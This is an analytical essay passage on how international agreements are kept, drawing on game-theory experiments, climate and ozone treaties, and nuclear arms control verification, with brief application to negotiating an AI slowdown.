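People may not behave like the programs that win tournaments. In laboratory experiments, experimenters tell subjects the chance that each round will be followed by another. For a subject who cares only about the money, this chance is the weight *w*. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers on such experiments, covering 2,415 subjects and about 157,000 choices. Most subjects played many games, usually with a new partner each time. The table gives the survey's estimates of how many people cooperate in the first round of a game under one set of payoffs. With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least a third.

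| Chance of another round | 0.105 | 0.5 | 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Experienced players respond strongly to the length of the horizon, but beginners hardly do. Governments and AI companies will negotiate a slowdown a few times at most. They can study other people's agreements, but they cannot play fifteen practice games, so the beginners' results in the top row may be the better guide to how they would behave.

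Across all the payoffs in the survey, 49% of subjects cooperated in the first round of the seventh game when cooperation could be an equilibrium, and 14% when it could not. Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had already found that when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it fell to low levels as subjects gained experience. So egoists seem to need a long enough future to cooperate, but that often isn't sufficient. In two experiments with the same 0.875 chance of another round, 86% of subjects cooperated under one set of payoffs and only about a third under the other, where anyone who cooperated with a partner who did not lost much more.

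The formula for *w* omits that loss because it assumes that each side knows the other is following the grim trigger. Suppose A is unsure whether B follows it or always races. The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the weight is 0.9. If B follows the grim trigger, A gets 30 over the whole game by doing the same and 14 by always racing. If B always races, A gets 9 by following the grim trigger and 10 by always racing. Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, and an easy one, because A should cooperate if there is even a 6% chance that B will. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 5 to 20, A gets 29 instead of 14 by always racing against the grim trigger, and needs to be at least 50% sure that B will cooperate. The weight of 0.9 satisfies the formula in both cases. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high rates of cooperation only where players needed little confidence that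 the other would cooperate.

The survey also has evidence on whether people cooperate out of calculation or conscience. In a dictator game, one person decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger. People who gave more were no more cooperative in repeated games where cooperation could be an equilibrium, although they were more cooperative where it could not. When asked about their motives, most subjects chose earning the most points in the long run. In an experiment by Reuben and Suetens, players could choose one move in case the round was the last and another in case it was not. They defected more often in the last round, and few cooperated in it even when they knew that the other player had.

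In games of known length, cooperation falls to almost nothing in the final round, as the theory predicts, but it is often common in the early rounds, when the players should already have foreseen the end. In the experiments reported in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó found significantly more cooperation when games ended at random than when players knew the length, even though both kinds of game lasted equally long on average.

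People also adapt to errors. In one set of experiments in the survey, chance altered players' choices, usually one time in eight. Strategies that overlooked a first breach or returned to cooperation after punishing one accounted for 74% of play, compared with 47% without errors. So laboratory subjects, like the better programs, can sustain some cooperation with imperfect information, though in several of these experiments that cooperation had gradually disappeared by the last round.

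### A disaster in place of a punisher

In all these games, the players have to punish each other to sustain cooperation. If a breach would bring disaster on everyone, including the violator, fear of that disaster might be enough to deter it, even in a game played only once. Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, argued that when countries know where a catastrophic threshold lies, the threat of catastrophe in effect enforces an agreement to stay on the safe side of it.

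*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this on 500 students in Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. In one version the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 per person. If everyone contributed 15, each took home €32.50, and if nobody contributed anything, each took home €16. In the other versions the students knew only the range in which the threshold lay, and a computerised wheel picked the number after they had contributed.

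Cooperation should depend on the width of that range. Suppose a player expects the others to do enough for the group to reach the top of the range. Holding back one expensive chip saves the player €0.95, net of the €0.05 the chip would have returned. If the range is 10 chips wide, holding it back also raises the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of €1.50, so the player contributes. If the range is 20 chips wide, the expected loss is €0.75, so the player does better to hold back. When the range is wider than 15.8 chips, the group is in a prisoner's dilemma, although all its members would still be better off if they contributed enough to rule out disaster.

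| Threshold | How the ten groups fared | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | eight avoided the disaster | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | four were certain to avoid it; six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | none avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | none avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | one group cut the risk by 7% | 18% |

The students had announced their pledges to one another before contributing. Almost everyone kept them when the threshold was certain, and hardly anyone did when it was very uncertain. The students came from the same university and played for the same stakes, but the uncertainty changed which choice paid them more.

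These experiments used small sums and identical players, so the exact figures do not carry over to governments, but the reasoning does, and it is discouraging for AI. Nobody knows how capable a system would have to be before its developers lost control of it, and informed guesses vary enormously, so a developer deciding whether to take one more step can tell itself that this step probably won't be the fatal one. Earlier experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg found that doubt about how bad the disaster would be did not weaken cooperation in this way. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* also reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold still cooperated more than groups facing no threshold.

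### Agreeing on the terms

In the games discussed so far, the players already know what cooperation consists of, but negotiators first have to choose among many possible agreements that favour different parties. In Fearon's model, the parties bargain over which agreement to adopt and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma to enforce it. Expecting to interact for a long time helps with enforcement but can make bargaining harder. If the parties expect the agreement to last for decades, each has more reason to hold out for better terms, because it would benefit from them for decades.

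In Fearon's model, two states each prefer a different one of two possible agreements, and both lose something every day until one concedes. In one of his examples, the better terms are worth 20% more than the worse ones and both states discount the future by 10% a year. In the slowest equilibrium, they take a year on average to agree. If they discount the future by only 5% a year, the average delay is two years, and at 1% it is ten years. The state that suffers less from having no agreement tends to hold out longer and get its way.

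The model's main weakness is that it leaves out compromise. If each state knows exactly what the other would accept and they can compromise, standard bargaining theory predicts that they will agree at once. But states usually don't know this, and holding out is one way for a state to show that it will not accept less. In the Kennedy Round of world trade talks, the decisive concessions came in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority expired. Fearon interprets the early Cold War arms race in a similar way. In 1955 John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up that bargaining power for little in return.

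Fearon also warns against concluding from such cases that cheating is a minor problem. States that expect any agreement to collapse have little reason to bargain hard over it. They may sign something vague or not negotiate at all, and researchers who study negotiations will miss these cases. Hard bargaining is therefore a mildly encouraging sign that the parties expect the agreement to hold.

Hard bargaining can also produce terms that are difficult to enforce. Suppose A holds out and gets 4 per round, leaving B with 2, when equal terms would have given each 3. Racing alone still yields 5, and mutual racing yields 1. A will then keep the agreement if its weight on the next round is at least 0.25, but B needs a weight of at least 0.75. A state that would suffer badly without an agreement may accept and keep such terms. As its position improves, it has less to fear from a breakdown and more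 reason to break the agreement or demand a new one.

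## The ozone and climate treaties, and what international regimes add

In Fearon's model, states negotiate one agreement and have only that agreement to protect. Real governments deal with each other on hundreds of subjects at once, mostly through standing arrangements such as the world trade rules. Political scientists call these arrangements regimes, meaning the principles, rules and procedures around which states' expectations converge on one subject. Few regimes can force their members to do anything, so it is unclear what they add to the threats and rewards that states can already use to influence one another.

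### Why egoists would build institutions

In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) argues that states would want regimes even if they were as selfish as the most pessimistic theorists suppose. He starts with an argument by the economist Ronald Coase. Soot from a paint factory ruins the washing at a laundry next door. The laundry could move its drying indoors for $20,000, or the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. Even if no law obliges the factory to act, the laundry can pay it $15,000 to clean up, which leaves each of them $5,000 better off. If states could bargain like this, they would need no authority above them. But Coase assumed clear legal rights, perfect information and costless bargaining, and world politics has none of these. Keohane's theory is that states build regimes to provide some of what is missing.

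The simplest benefit of an international regime is that it makes bargaining easier. It gives governments a place to meet, a permanent staff, and general rules they don't have to renegotiate for each new question. It also groups related subjects, so a government can give way on one and get something back on another.

Keohane thinks information matters more. A state considering a treaty is like someone buying a used car from a seller who knows its faults better than the buyer does. The buyer offers less, or walks away, even when the car is good. Regimes reduce this suspicion by setting standards by which everyone can judge a government's conduct, and their staff can collect and share the facts. Keohane adds that American officials who complain that their government leaks "like a sieve" overlook an advantage. Outsiders can see what an open government intends, whereas a secretive one may fail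 to convince them even when it is sincere.

Regimes also give governments a reason to comply when a rule becomes inconvenient. Suppose a country's makers of nuts and bolts want import quotas. The quotas may serve what Keohane calls the government's "myopic self-interest", meaning its interest in that issue considered alone. But the government also wants to export semiconductors, and if the quotas break the trade rules, its partners could retaliate against those exports or trust it less in the next negotiation. Because the regime links these issues, the government has to weigh the quotas against its future dealings with the same partners.

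Keohane acknowledges that these pressures can be weak. Retaliation also hurts the state that retaliates, and if a breach does a little harm to many countries, none has much reason to respond. By 1984 the members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) had used its provisions for retaliation only once, without success. He calls the fear of setting a bad precedent "a weak reed", because an egoist counts only its own share of the damage. He relies more on reputation, since a violator itself bears the damage to its reputation. As in Hobbes's reply to the Foole, reputation deters only a violator that expects to be discovered and will still need partners.

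The theory also explains how self-interested actors maintain a regime better than it explains how they create one. The United States built much of the postwar economic order when it was far stronger than its partners. Keohane argues that the order could outlast that dominance because members found it useful and hard to replace. Without a dominant power or a severe crisis, self-interested actors may never create a regime.

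### Do institutions only mirror power?

Realists, who see world politics mainly as a contest for security and power, doubt that regimes do much even once they exist. Mearsheimer (1994) argues in *The False Promise of International Institutions* that the strongest states write the rules to preserve their own position, and that the rules have no independent effect on what states do. He grants that NATO, his example, helped prevent a third world war, but says that the balance between the two superpowers kept the peace and that NATO was the tool the United States used to manage its side of that balance.

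Mearsheimer also thinks that Keohane's theory addresses only half the problem, which is how states can stop each other from cheating. A state that fears its partner must also ask who gains more from a deal that both sides keep. If an agreement makes A richer by 10 and B richer by 20, A has gained but may be less safe, because B can spend the difference on weapons. Cheating is also more dangerous in military affairs, where a sudden advantage might let the cheat defeat its victim.

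Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, replied that governments spend a lot of money and effort on institutions, which would be odd if institutions did nothing. They argue that whether an institution exists matters even when power and interests are the same. They did not claim that NATO could have kept the peace regardless of the balance of power. Mearsheimer had predicted in 1990 that NATO and the European Community would probably weaken without the Soviet threat, but five years later both were expanding.

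The best evidence that regimes matter comes from Ronald Mitchell's study of treaties meant to stop oil tankers from discharging oily water at sea. Limits on how much oil a ship could discharge did little, because hardly anyone could catch a ship doing it in mid-ocean. Rules on how shipyards had to build the tanks worked far better, because inspectors could check the tanks in port. The shipping powers and their interests were much the same in both cases, so power can't easily explain the difference.

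Keohane and Martin answer that states worry less about unequal gains when the joint benefits are large or when more than two states are involved, and that institutions can ease the worry by disclosing who is gaining what. This is a fair answer for trade among dozens of countries, but Mearsheimer's position remains fairly strong where two rivals dominate and the subject of the deal is a source of power. Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, still calls great power competition "endemic" to the modern state system.

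### A treaty with three members

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, models how many states would join a given treaty, which neither side of this argument specifies. Suppose that countries face a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each country can cut its pollution at a cost of 10, and each cut benefits every country by 4, including the one that makes it. A country that cuts alone pays 10 to gain 4, so it loses 6. If 100 countries all cut, each pays 10 and gains 400.

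| Countries that cut | Each of them gets | Every other country gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 100 | 390 | none left |

Now suppose countries can choose whether to sign a treaty, and the members decide together whether to cut. If only one or two countries sign, they would lose by cutting, so they don't. If three sign, each gets 2 by cutting, compared with 0 if nobody cuts. If one of the three leaves, the remaining two stop cutting and the leaver's payoff falls from 2 to 0, so each member stays.

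A fourth country has no such reason to stay. It gets 6 as a member. If it leaves, the other three keep cutting because they still do better that way than by stopping, and it gets 12. The same is true of a fifth or a fiftieth member, so the stable treaty has three members whether the world contains ten countries or two hundred. In general, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit, which here is 10/4, or 2.5.

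In theory, a grim trigger, under which the other countries stop cutting emissions for good if anyone leaves, could sustain a treaty of any size among patient countries. Barrett objects that the remaining countries would renegotiate rather than carry out the threat. If one country leaves a treaty of 100, the other 99 each get a payoff of 386 if they keep cutting and zero if they stop. The country that leaves can expect them to keep cutting, so its own payoff rises from 390 to 396.

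Barrett therefore looks for punishments that the punishers would still want to impose after talking it over. The best he finds requires a returning cheat to cut emissions alone for a time while the others make no cuts. With three countries, each punisher gets 4 from the cheat's lone cut, against 2 if all three went straight back to cooperating, so they prefer to punish. With four countries, going straight back gives each of them 6, so they let the cheat off, and the limit is again three countries.

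By the same formula, a treaty among all 150 countries in the world is stable if the cost is 149 and the benefit is 1, but each country gains only 1 from it. If the benefit rises, cooperation becomes more valuable but the stable treaty gets smaller. In this model, then, broad treaties are stable where they achieve little. The prospects are better for problems that involve few countries. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, cites the North Pacific fur seal treaty, which had four members, as a success.

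Barrett also tried assuming that every state keeps any treaty it signs because international law requires it. The treaty in this example still had only three members. The worst a member can do by cheating is to behave as if it had left, so a treaty that can deter countries from leaving can deter cheating too. The difficulty is getting states to join, which no law obliges them to do.

The model assumes that countries are identical, that they either cut emissions or don't, and that they cannot pay or penalise each other in any other way. The ozone treaty was not bound by Barrett's limit, largely because these assumptions did not hold for it.

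### How Montreal got everyone in

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments required a complete phase-out. Every member of the United Nations has now joined the protocol. Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

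Rich countries hardly faced a dilemma. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the CFC cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion. The country would gain about $3.6 trillion if other countries complied, mainly from preventing deaths from skin cancer, and about $1.4 trillion if it acted alone. A country with these payoffs would make the cuts whatever other countries did. Barrett infers that every industrial country would have wanted to ban CFCs unilaterally, which left the treaty less to achieve than its fame suggests. It still had to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to places outside the treaty.

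It helped that few companies made CFCs. DuPont alone produced about a quarter of the world's supply. Governments had few factories to watch, and the big producers could hope to profit from selling substitutes, as long as nobody could undercut them by selling CFCs.

The treaty banned trade with non-members in CFCs and, later, in some products that contained them. To add such a ban to Barrett's model, take ten countries with the same costs and benefits as before, and suppose that a country loses 2 for each country it cannot trade with. Joining still has a net cost of 6 before trade is counted, but it opens trade with every member and closes trade with every outsider. If five of the other nine have joined, a newcomer gains 10 in trade and loses 8, which is too little to offset the 6. If seven have joined, it gains 14 and loses 4, so it signs. *Earth stewardship* describes this as a change from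 a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game. Once enough countries have joined, every country wants to be a member, but no country will join a treaty that has no members yet.

The negotiators also protected countries from being bound almost alone. The protocol would take effect only when at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it.

A trade ban must also be credible, because members lose business by applying it. Here they had a selfish reason to apply it, since factories outside the treaty could otherwise have taken over the sales that members' own companies were giving up.

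Poorer countries needed a further incentive to join, because they used few CFCs, wanted cheap refrigerators, and had not caused the damage. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay for these countries' conversion to substitutes, and gave them ten extra years to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Like the laundry that pays the paint factory in Coase's example, the rich countries gained so much from each cut that they could cover its cost and still be better off. Self-interest was therefore enough to justify the bargain, although generosity may also have motivated some of the people who made it.

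### The missing CFC-11

CFC-11 was used mainly to make insulating foam, and by 2010 its reported production was close to zero. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the gas was disappearing from the air more slowly than expected. Emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, so somebody was probably making it again.

In 2019 a second team, led by Matthew Rigby and Sunyoung Park, used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace between 40% and 60% of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile approached Chinese foam makers, and eighteen companies admitted to using CFC-11 because it was cheaper.

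China's government inspected factories, closed illegal production sites and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about their level before the increase, and world emissions dropped by about a quarter in one year. The other members did not cut off trade or impose any other formal penalty.

This episode supports Keohane on the value of information and reputation. Publicity was enough to get a powerful state to act against its own companies. But this was an easy test because, as far as anyone has shown, private firms broke the rules without orders from Beijing, and stopping them cost the country very little. About six years passed between the start of the increase and the first public report. The treaty's own reporting system, which relies on what governments declare, did not detect the increase. Ozone damage builds up gradually, so there was still time to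 respond. A six-year delay would be too long where a cheat could gain a decisive lead in one year.

### Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited industrial countries' greenhouse gas emissions from 2008 to 2012. Countries had much weaker self-interested reasons to support it than they had for the ozone treaty. In comparing the two treaties, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used an early estimate by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that Kyoto would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. Later estimates of the damage from climate change are far higher, but governments were relying on figures like these when they made their decisions, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

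According to *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, a climate treaty must give countries reasons to join with a serious commitment, stay in, and comply. The Kyoto Protocol penalized only failure to comply. A country that exceeded its limit lost the right to sell allowances and had to make up the excess in the next period with 30% added, so an overshoot of 100 million tonnes would take 130 million tonnes off its next allowance. But each country negotiated its own next allowance, so it could ask for an extra 130 million tonnes to offset the penalty, or refuse to have an allowance at all. Under the protocol, penalties would also be legally binding only if members adopted them by amendment, which they never did.

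Canada had promised under the Kyoto Protocol to bring its emissions 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17% above it. In December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw, and said that staying would mean spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on other countries' allowances. The treaty let any member withdraw on a year's notice. Canada's withdrawal took effect sixteen days before the end of the period in which it was going to miss its target, so there was no formal breach to punish.

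Nobody tried to punish Canada informally either. The remaining members could have raised their own emissions in reply, but that would have hurt them as well as Canada, and the treaty contained no trade measures against outsiders. Adding such measures would have been harder than it was for CFCs, because only a few products contained CFCs, whereas almost everything countries trade takes fossil fuel to make or move. Banning trade in all those goods would be so expensive that no outsider would believe the threat. Nordhaus later proposed a milder version, a "climate club" whose members give each other trade benefits that outsiders don't get.

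### Did the treaties change what states did?

All 36 countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol with a target met it, some by buying allowances, but events outside the treaty made this easier. The former communist countries had met their targets years in advance, when their heavy industry collapsed, and the 2008 financial crisis reduced emissions almost everywhere else.

High compliance with treaties is often weaker evidence of cooperation than it seems. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) responds to scholars who observed that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement, and concluded that enforcement hardly matters. The paper compares them to a school board member who finds that the local orchestra makes no more mistakes after a 75% cut in rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She hasn't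 noticed that the orchestra has switched from Mahler to easier pieces. States also choose what to attempt, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect everyone to break.

Downs and his co-authors therefore ask how deep a treaty is, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In one of their examples, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. If they agree to cut them by 5%, the threat of two rounds of punishment is enough to make both comply. As the cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's value, so the punishment has to last longer. Even if it lasts forever, the largest cut the two countries can sustain is about 37%.

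By this standard, the early Montreal Protocol was fairly shallow for the countries that led it. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found in 1997 that the CFC cuts of the late 1980s were consistent with what countries would have done voluntarily. The later phase-out in poorer countries is harder to explain this way, because several of them joined only after the trade ban and the fund had changed what they stood to gain.

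Researchers have had the same argument about the International Monetary Fund, whose members can accept an article of its charter that forbids them to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that accepted the article were less likely to impose such restrictions afterwards. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that those governments had usually removed their restrictions before accepting it, and that the Fund encouraged countries to accept when they were ready. Once she allowed for which governments accept, most of the effect disappeared. On her account, the article screened states more than it constrained them. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared governments that had accepted the article with similar ones that had not, and still found an effect. The dispute depends on how well researchers can measure a government's intentions before it accepts, and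 it has no clean solution because countries are not assigned to treaties at random.

The widest survey of the evidence, published by Steven Hoffman and colleagues in 2022, found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved them. Over ten years, the team reviewed 24,096 records, found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects in numbers, and combined the results of the 82 better ones. One of the team's leaders described the work for Democracy Without Borders, an advocacy group. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, advises policymakers that enforcement mechanisms could make other kinds of treaty more effective. No other feature of treaty design showed such promise.

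This average can hide a few great successes, and comparisons between members and non-members can miss a treaty's effect if it changes the behaviour of both. Still, a theory of self-interest would predict the exception for trade. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out that trade agreements are exchanges. If a country closes its market, the partner that loses sales can bring a claim and withdraw a concession of its own. A government that mistreats its prisoners takes nothing from the other parties to a human rights treaty, and they cannot sensibly retaliate by mistreating their own prisoners.

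Another finding from the survey is harder to explain by self-interest. The treaties that worked seemed to do so less through slow legal processes than through socialisation and norms, as officials and publics came to regard certain conduct as normal. A defender of pure self-interest could reply that a norm is often just a settled expectation about what others will do and resent. The survey cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

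### What the scientists contributed

Explaining the Montreal Protocol by its costs and benefits assumes that governments knew what they were. Nobody knew in 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would rise to the stratosphere and destroy ozone there. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but its cause was still in dispute when negotiators met in Montreal. They agreed to halve a profitable industry's output, relying largely on theory and computer models.

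The political scientist Peter Haas argued in 1992 that an "epistemic community" made this possible, meaning a network of experts who shared an understanding of the problem and of what to do about it. Some of them worked inside the US government and the UN's environment programme. They told governments what was at stake and helped write the American position. Krasner's *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, the essay that introduced the standard definition of a regime, lists knowledge, along with self-interest and power, among five factors that can explain why regimes develop.

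The timing of DuPont's decision supports Haas. In March 1988 a large scientific review concluded that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within two weeks DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, though its commercial position had not changed. The positions of Britain and France are harder to explain by self-interest alone, since both resisted deep cuts in 1986 although their citizens faced the same ultraviolet light as Americans.

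Barrett replies that an active epistemic community is not enough if the payoffs are wrong. Climate change supports his view. Since 1988 governments have had a standing panel of scientists, larger than any group that advised the ozone negotiators, yet Canada still withdrew from Kyoto. The two positions are compatible, because a government has to know that a gas causes cancer before it has an interest in banning it, but it will still weigh the cancers against the cost of a ban. In either case the experts spread a shared belief, which even Kant's self-interested devils could hold.

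The American cost estimate is less consistent with pure self-interest. Its trillions of dollars in benefits included preventing cancers in people who had not yet been born, and the officials who approved the treaty would be dead before most of those people could thank them. The ban looks like plain self-interest only if a state's interests include those of its citizens a century from now. A government that thought no further than the next election would have counted the $21 billion cost and very little of the benefit.

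## Nuclear arms limits and the ban on biological weapons

Immediate self-interest was enough to make the United States and the Soviet Union want limits on nuclear weapons, without any concern for people a century away. By the late 1960s each could destroy the other within an hour, and both were spending heavily to keep up with the other's arsenal. Over the next four decades they agreed on a series of limits and mostly kept them, despite having very little goodwill toward each other. In 1972 they also signed a ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union violated on an enormous scale. Since the rivals were the same in both cases, explaining the different outcomes requires looking at what each could gain by cheating and how much cheating the other could detect.

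### What the superpowers gained from limits

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the first nuclear limits in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a five-year freeze on most launchers for long-range missiles. If one country builds a defence that can stop 1,000 missiles, the other has a reason to build 2,000. If both build the defences and then the extra missiles, both will have spent a great deal of money and be as vulnerable as before.

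They also had separate reasons to sign. The Soviet Union was adding missiles quickly and Congress was reluctant to pay for more American ones, so the freeze limited a Soviet buildup that Washington was unlikely to match. Moscow feared American missile-defence technology, which the ABM Treaty restricted. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, identifies disarmament, stability and advantage as three aims that states pursue in such talks, and argues that the Nixon administration pursued several of them at once in the treaty. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, adds that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics. A state can pursue any of these aims without concern for the other side.

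### Seeing a breach in time

The two governments had discussed a similar freeze in 1964 and failed to agree. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes the later success to satellites. By 1972 each side could count the other's missile silos from orbit without asking permission, and both agreements barred the parties from interfering with satellites or deliberately hiding weapons from them. Silos take a long time to dig, so each side would notice cheating well before the other had finished enough silos to matter.

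Satellites were less useful for monitoring missiles on trucks, which could move at night. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Many of these were mobile, so verifying the ban required inspectors on the ground. The inspectors watched the two countries destroy 2,692 missiles by 1991.

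New START, signed in 2010, combined these methods. It let each side deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged data on their forces twice a year and notified each other when they moved or changed a weapon. Inspectors could visit a missile base at short notice, choose one missile and count its warheads. The host country covered the warheads first so that the inspectors could count them without learning how they were built.

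Such inspections do not have to catch every fraud. Suppose a country has put undeclared warheads on one missile in ten. Ten random checks, the most that New START allowed in a year, would miss all of them 35% of the time, and twenty would miss them only 12% of the time. A fraud that size would also achieve very little, because even with a hundred extra warheads, neither country could destroy all the other's submarines and avoid retaliation. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because cheating on it changes the balance of power less.

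Even an open rush to rearm would take time. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that both arsenals could nearly double if each country fully loaded its missiles and bombers. American bombers could take on hundreds of weapons within days or weeks, but adding warheads to the submarines would take many months, because each boat would have to return to port in turn. Each side would therefore have had time to respond before the other could gain a decisive advantage by cheating.

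### How the treaties ended

Cheating ended fewer of these agreements than one might expect.

| Agreement | How it ended | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | The United States withdrew in 2002 | A new president wanted missile defences |
| SALT II, 1979 | The Senate never ratified it; the United States exceeded its limits in 1986 | The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, then alleged Soviet violations |
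| INF Treaty, 1987 | The United States withdrew in 2019 | A banned Russian missile, along with concern about China |
| START I, 1991 | It expired in 2009 | It reached the end of its term |
| New START, 2010 | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; the limits expired in 2026 | The war in Ukraine, then American demands for a different treaty |

The ABM Treaty survived a serious breach. In 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, although the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders. The United States complained for six years without leaving the treaty. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation, and it later dismantled the radar. George W. Bush withdrew in 2002 because his administration wanted defences against countries such as North Korea and no longer thought that a weakened Russia could do much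 to retaliate.

The INF Treaty is the best example of a state leaving an agreement after detecting cheating. Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001, as its terms provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. Five years later the Trump administration withdrew, also complaining that China, which had never joined, could build as many such missiles as it liked. A 2026 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents stop. The five-year delay supports this complaint. But withdrawing freed Russia to deploy the missile openly, which gives a self-interested state good reason to hesitate.

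New START nearly lapsed in 2021 before President Biden agreed to a five-year extension two weeks after taking office. In 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation and demanded an end to American support for Ukraine. Both countries stopped exchanging data but said they would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The US State Department later reported that Russia had not gone far above the limits, though it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. The Federation of American Scientists notes that American intelligence reached this judgement without any inspectors in Russia.

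In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's central limits for another year. Donald Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that American officials wanted a treaty that also covered Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal, but China refused to take part. The French Foreign Ministry's *Expiry of the New START Treaty* (2026) blamed Russia, citing its 2023 suspension of the treaty. The United States and Russia both contributed to the treaty's end, and neither let it lapse because it had caught the other cheating on a large scale.

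Six days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. This is tit for tat with no legal obligation and no inspectors, and it had produced no new treaty by the end of the year. On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026), and Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) noted that there were still no arms negotiations of any kind.

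Political change can also make agreements possible. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that states do not negotiate with a rival they are sure will cheat. If upheaval in the rival's politics makes them less sure, an agreement becomes worth trying, provided it comes with intrusive monitoring. In September 1987, Ronald Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Reagan signed the INF Treaty three months later, and Vaynman thinks this uncertainty probably helped bring it about.

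### When openness is dangerous

Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. The usual explanation for why there are so few is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state that intends to comply could remove the fear by letting its rival inspect. They ask why such states so often refuse inspections.

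In their model, state B can secretly try to arm, and state A can reward B for holding back. Suppose the attempt costs B 1, has a 10% chance of succeeding before A can respond, and would be worth 100 to B if it succeeded. B's expected gain is 10 − 1, or 9. The reward for complying is worth 20, and B loses it if A finds out. A always finds out if the attempt succeeds, because B then uses its new strength to bargain. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability *t*. Leaving out discounting, B complies if

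20 × (0.1 + 0.9*t*) ≥ 9,

so *t* must be at least 39%. If B can arm twice as fast, with a 20% chance of success, the same calculation requires *t* to be at least 94%.

B can raise *t* by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors may also learn where B's defences are weak. At some level of openness, A would gain more by using this knowledge in an attack or an arms race than by keeping the agreement. So there is a minimum level of openness that satisfies A and a maximum that is safe for B. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement will work, even though both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

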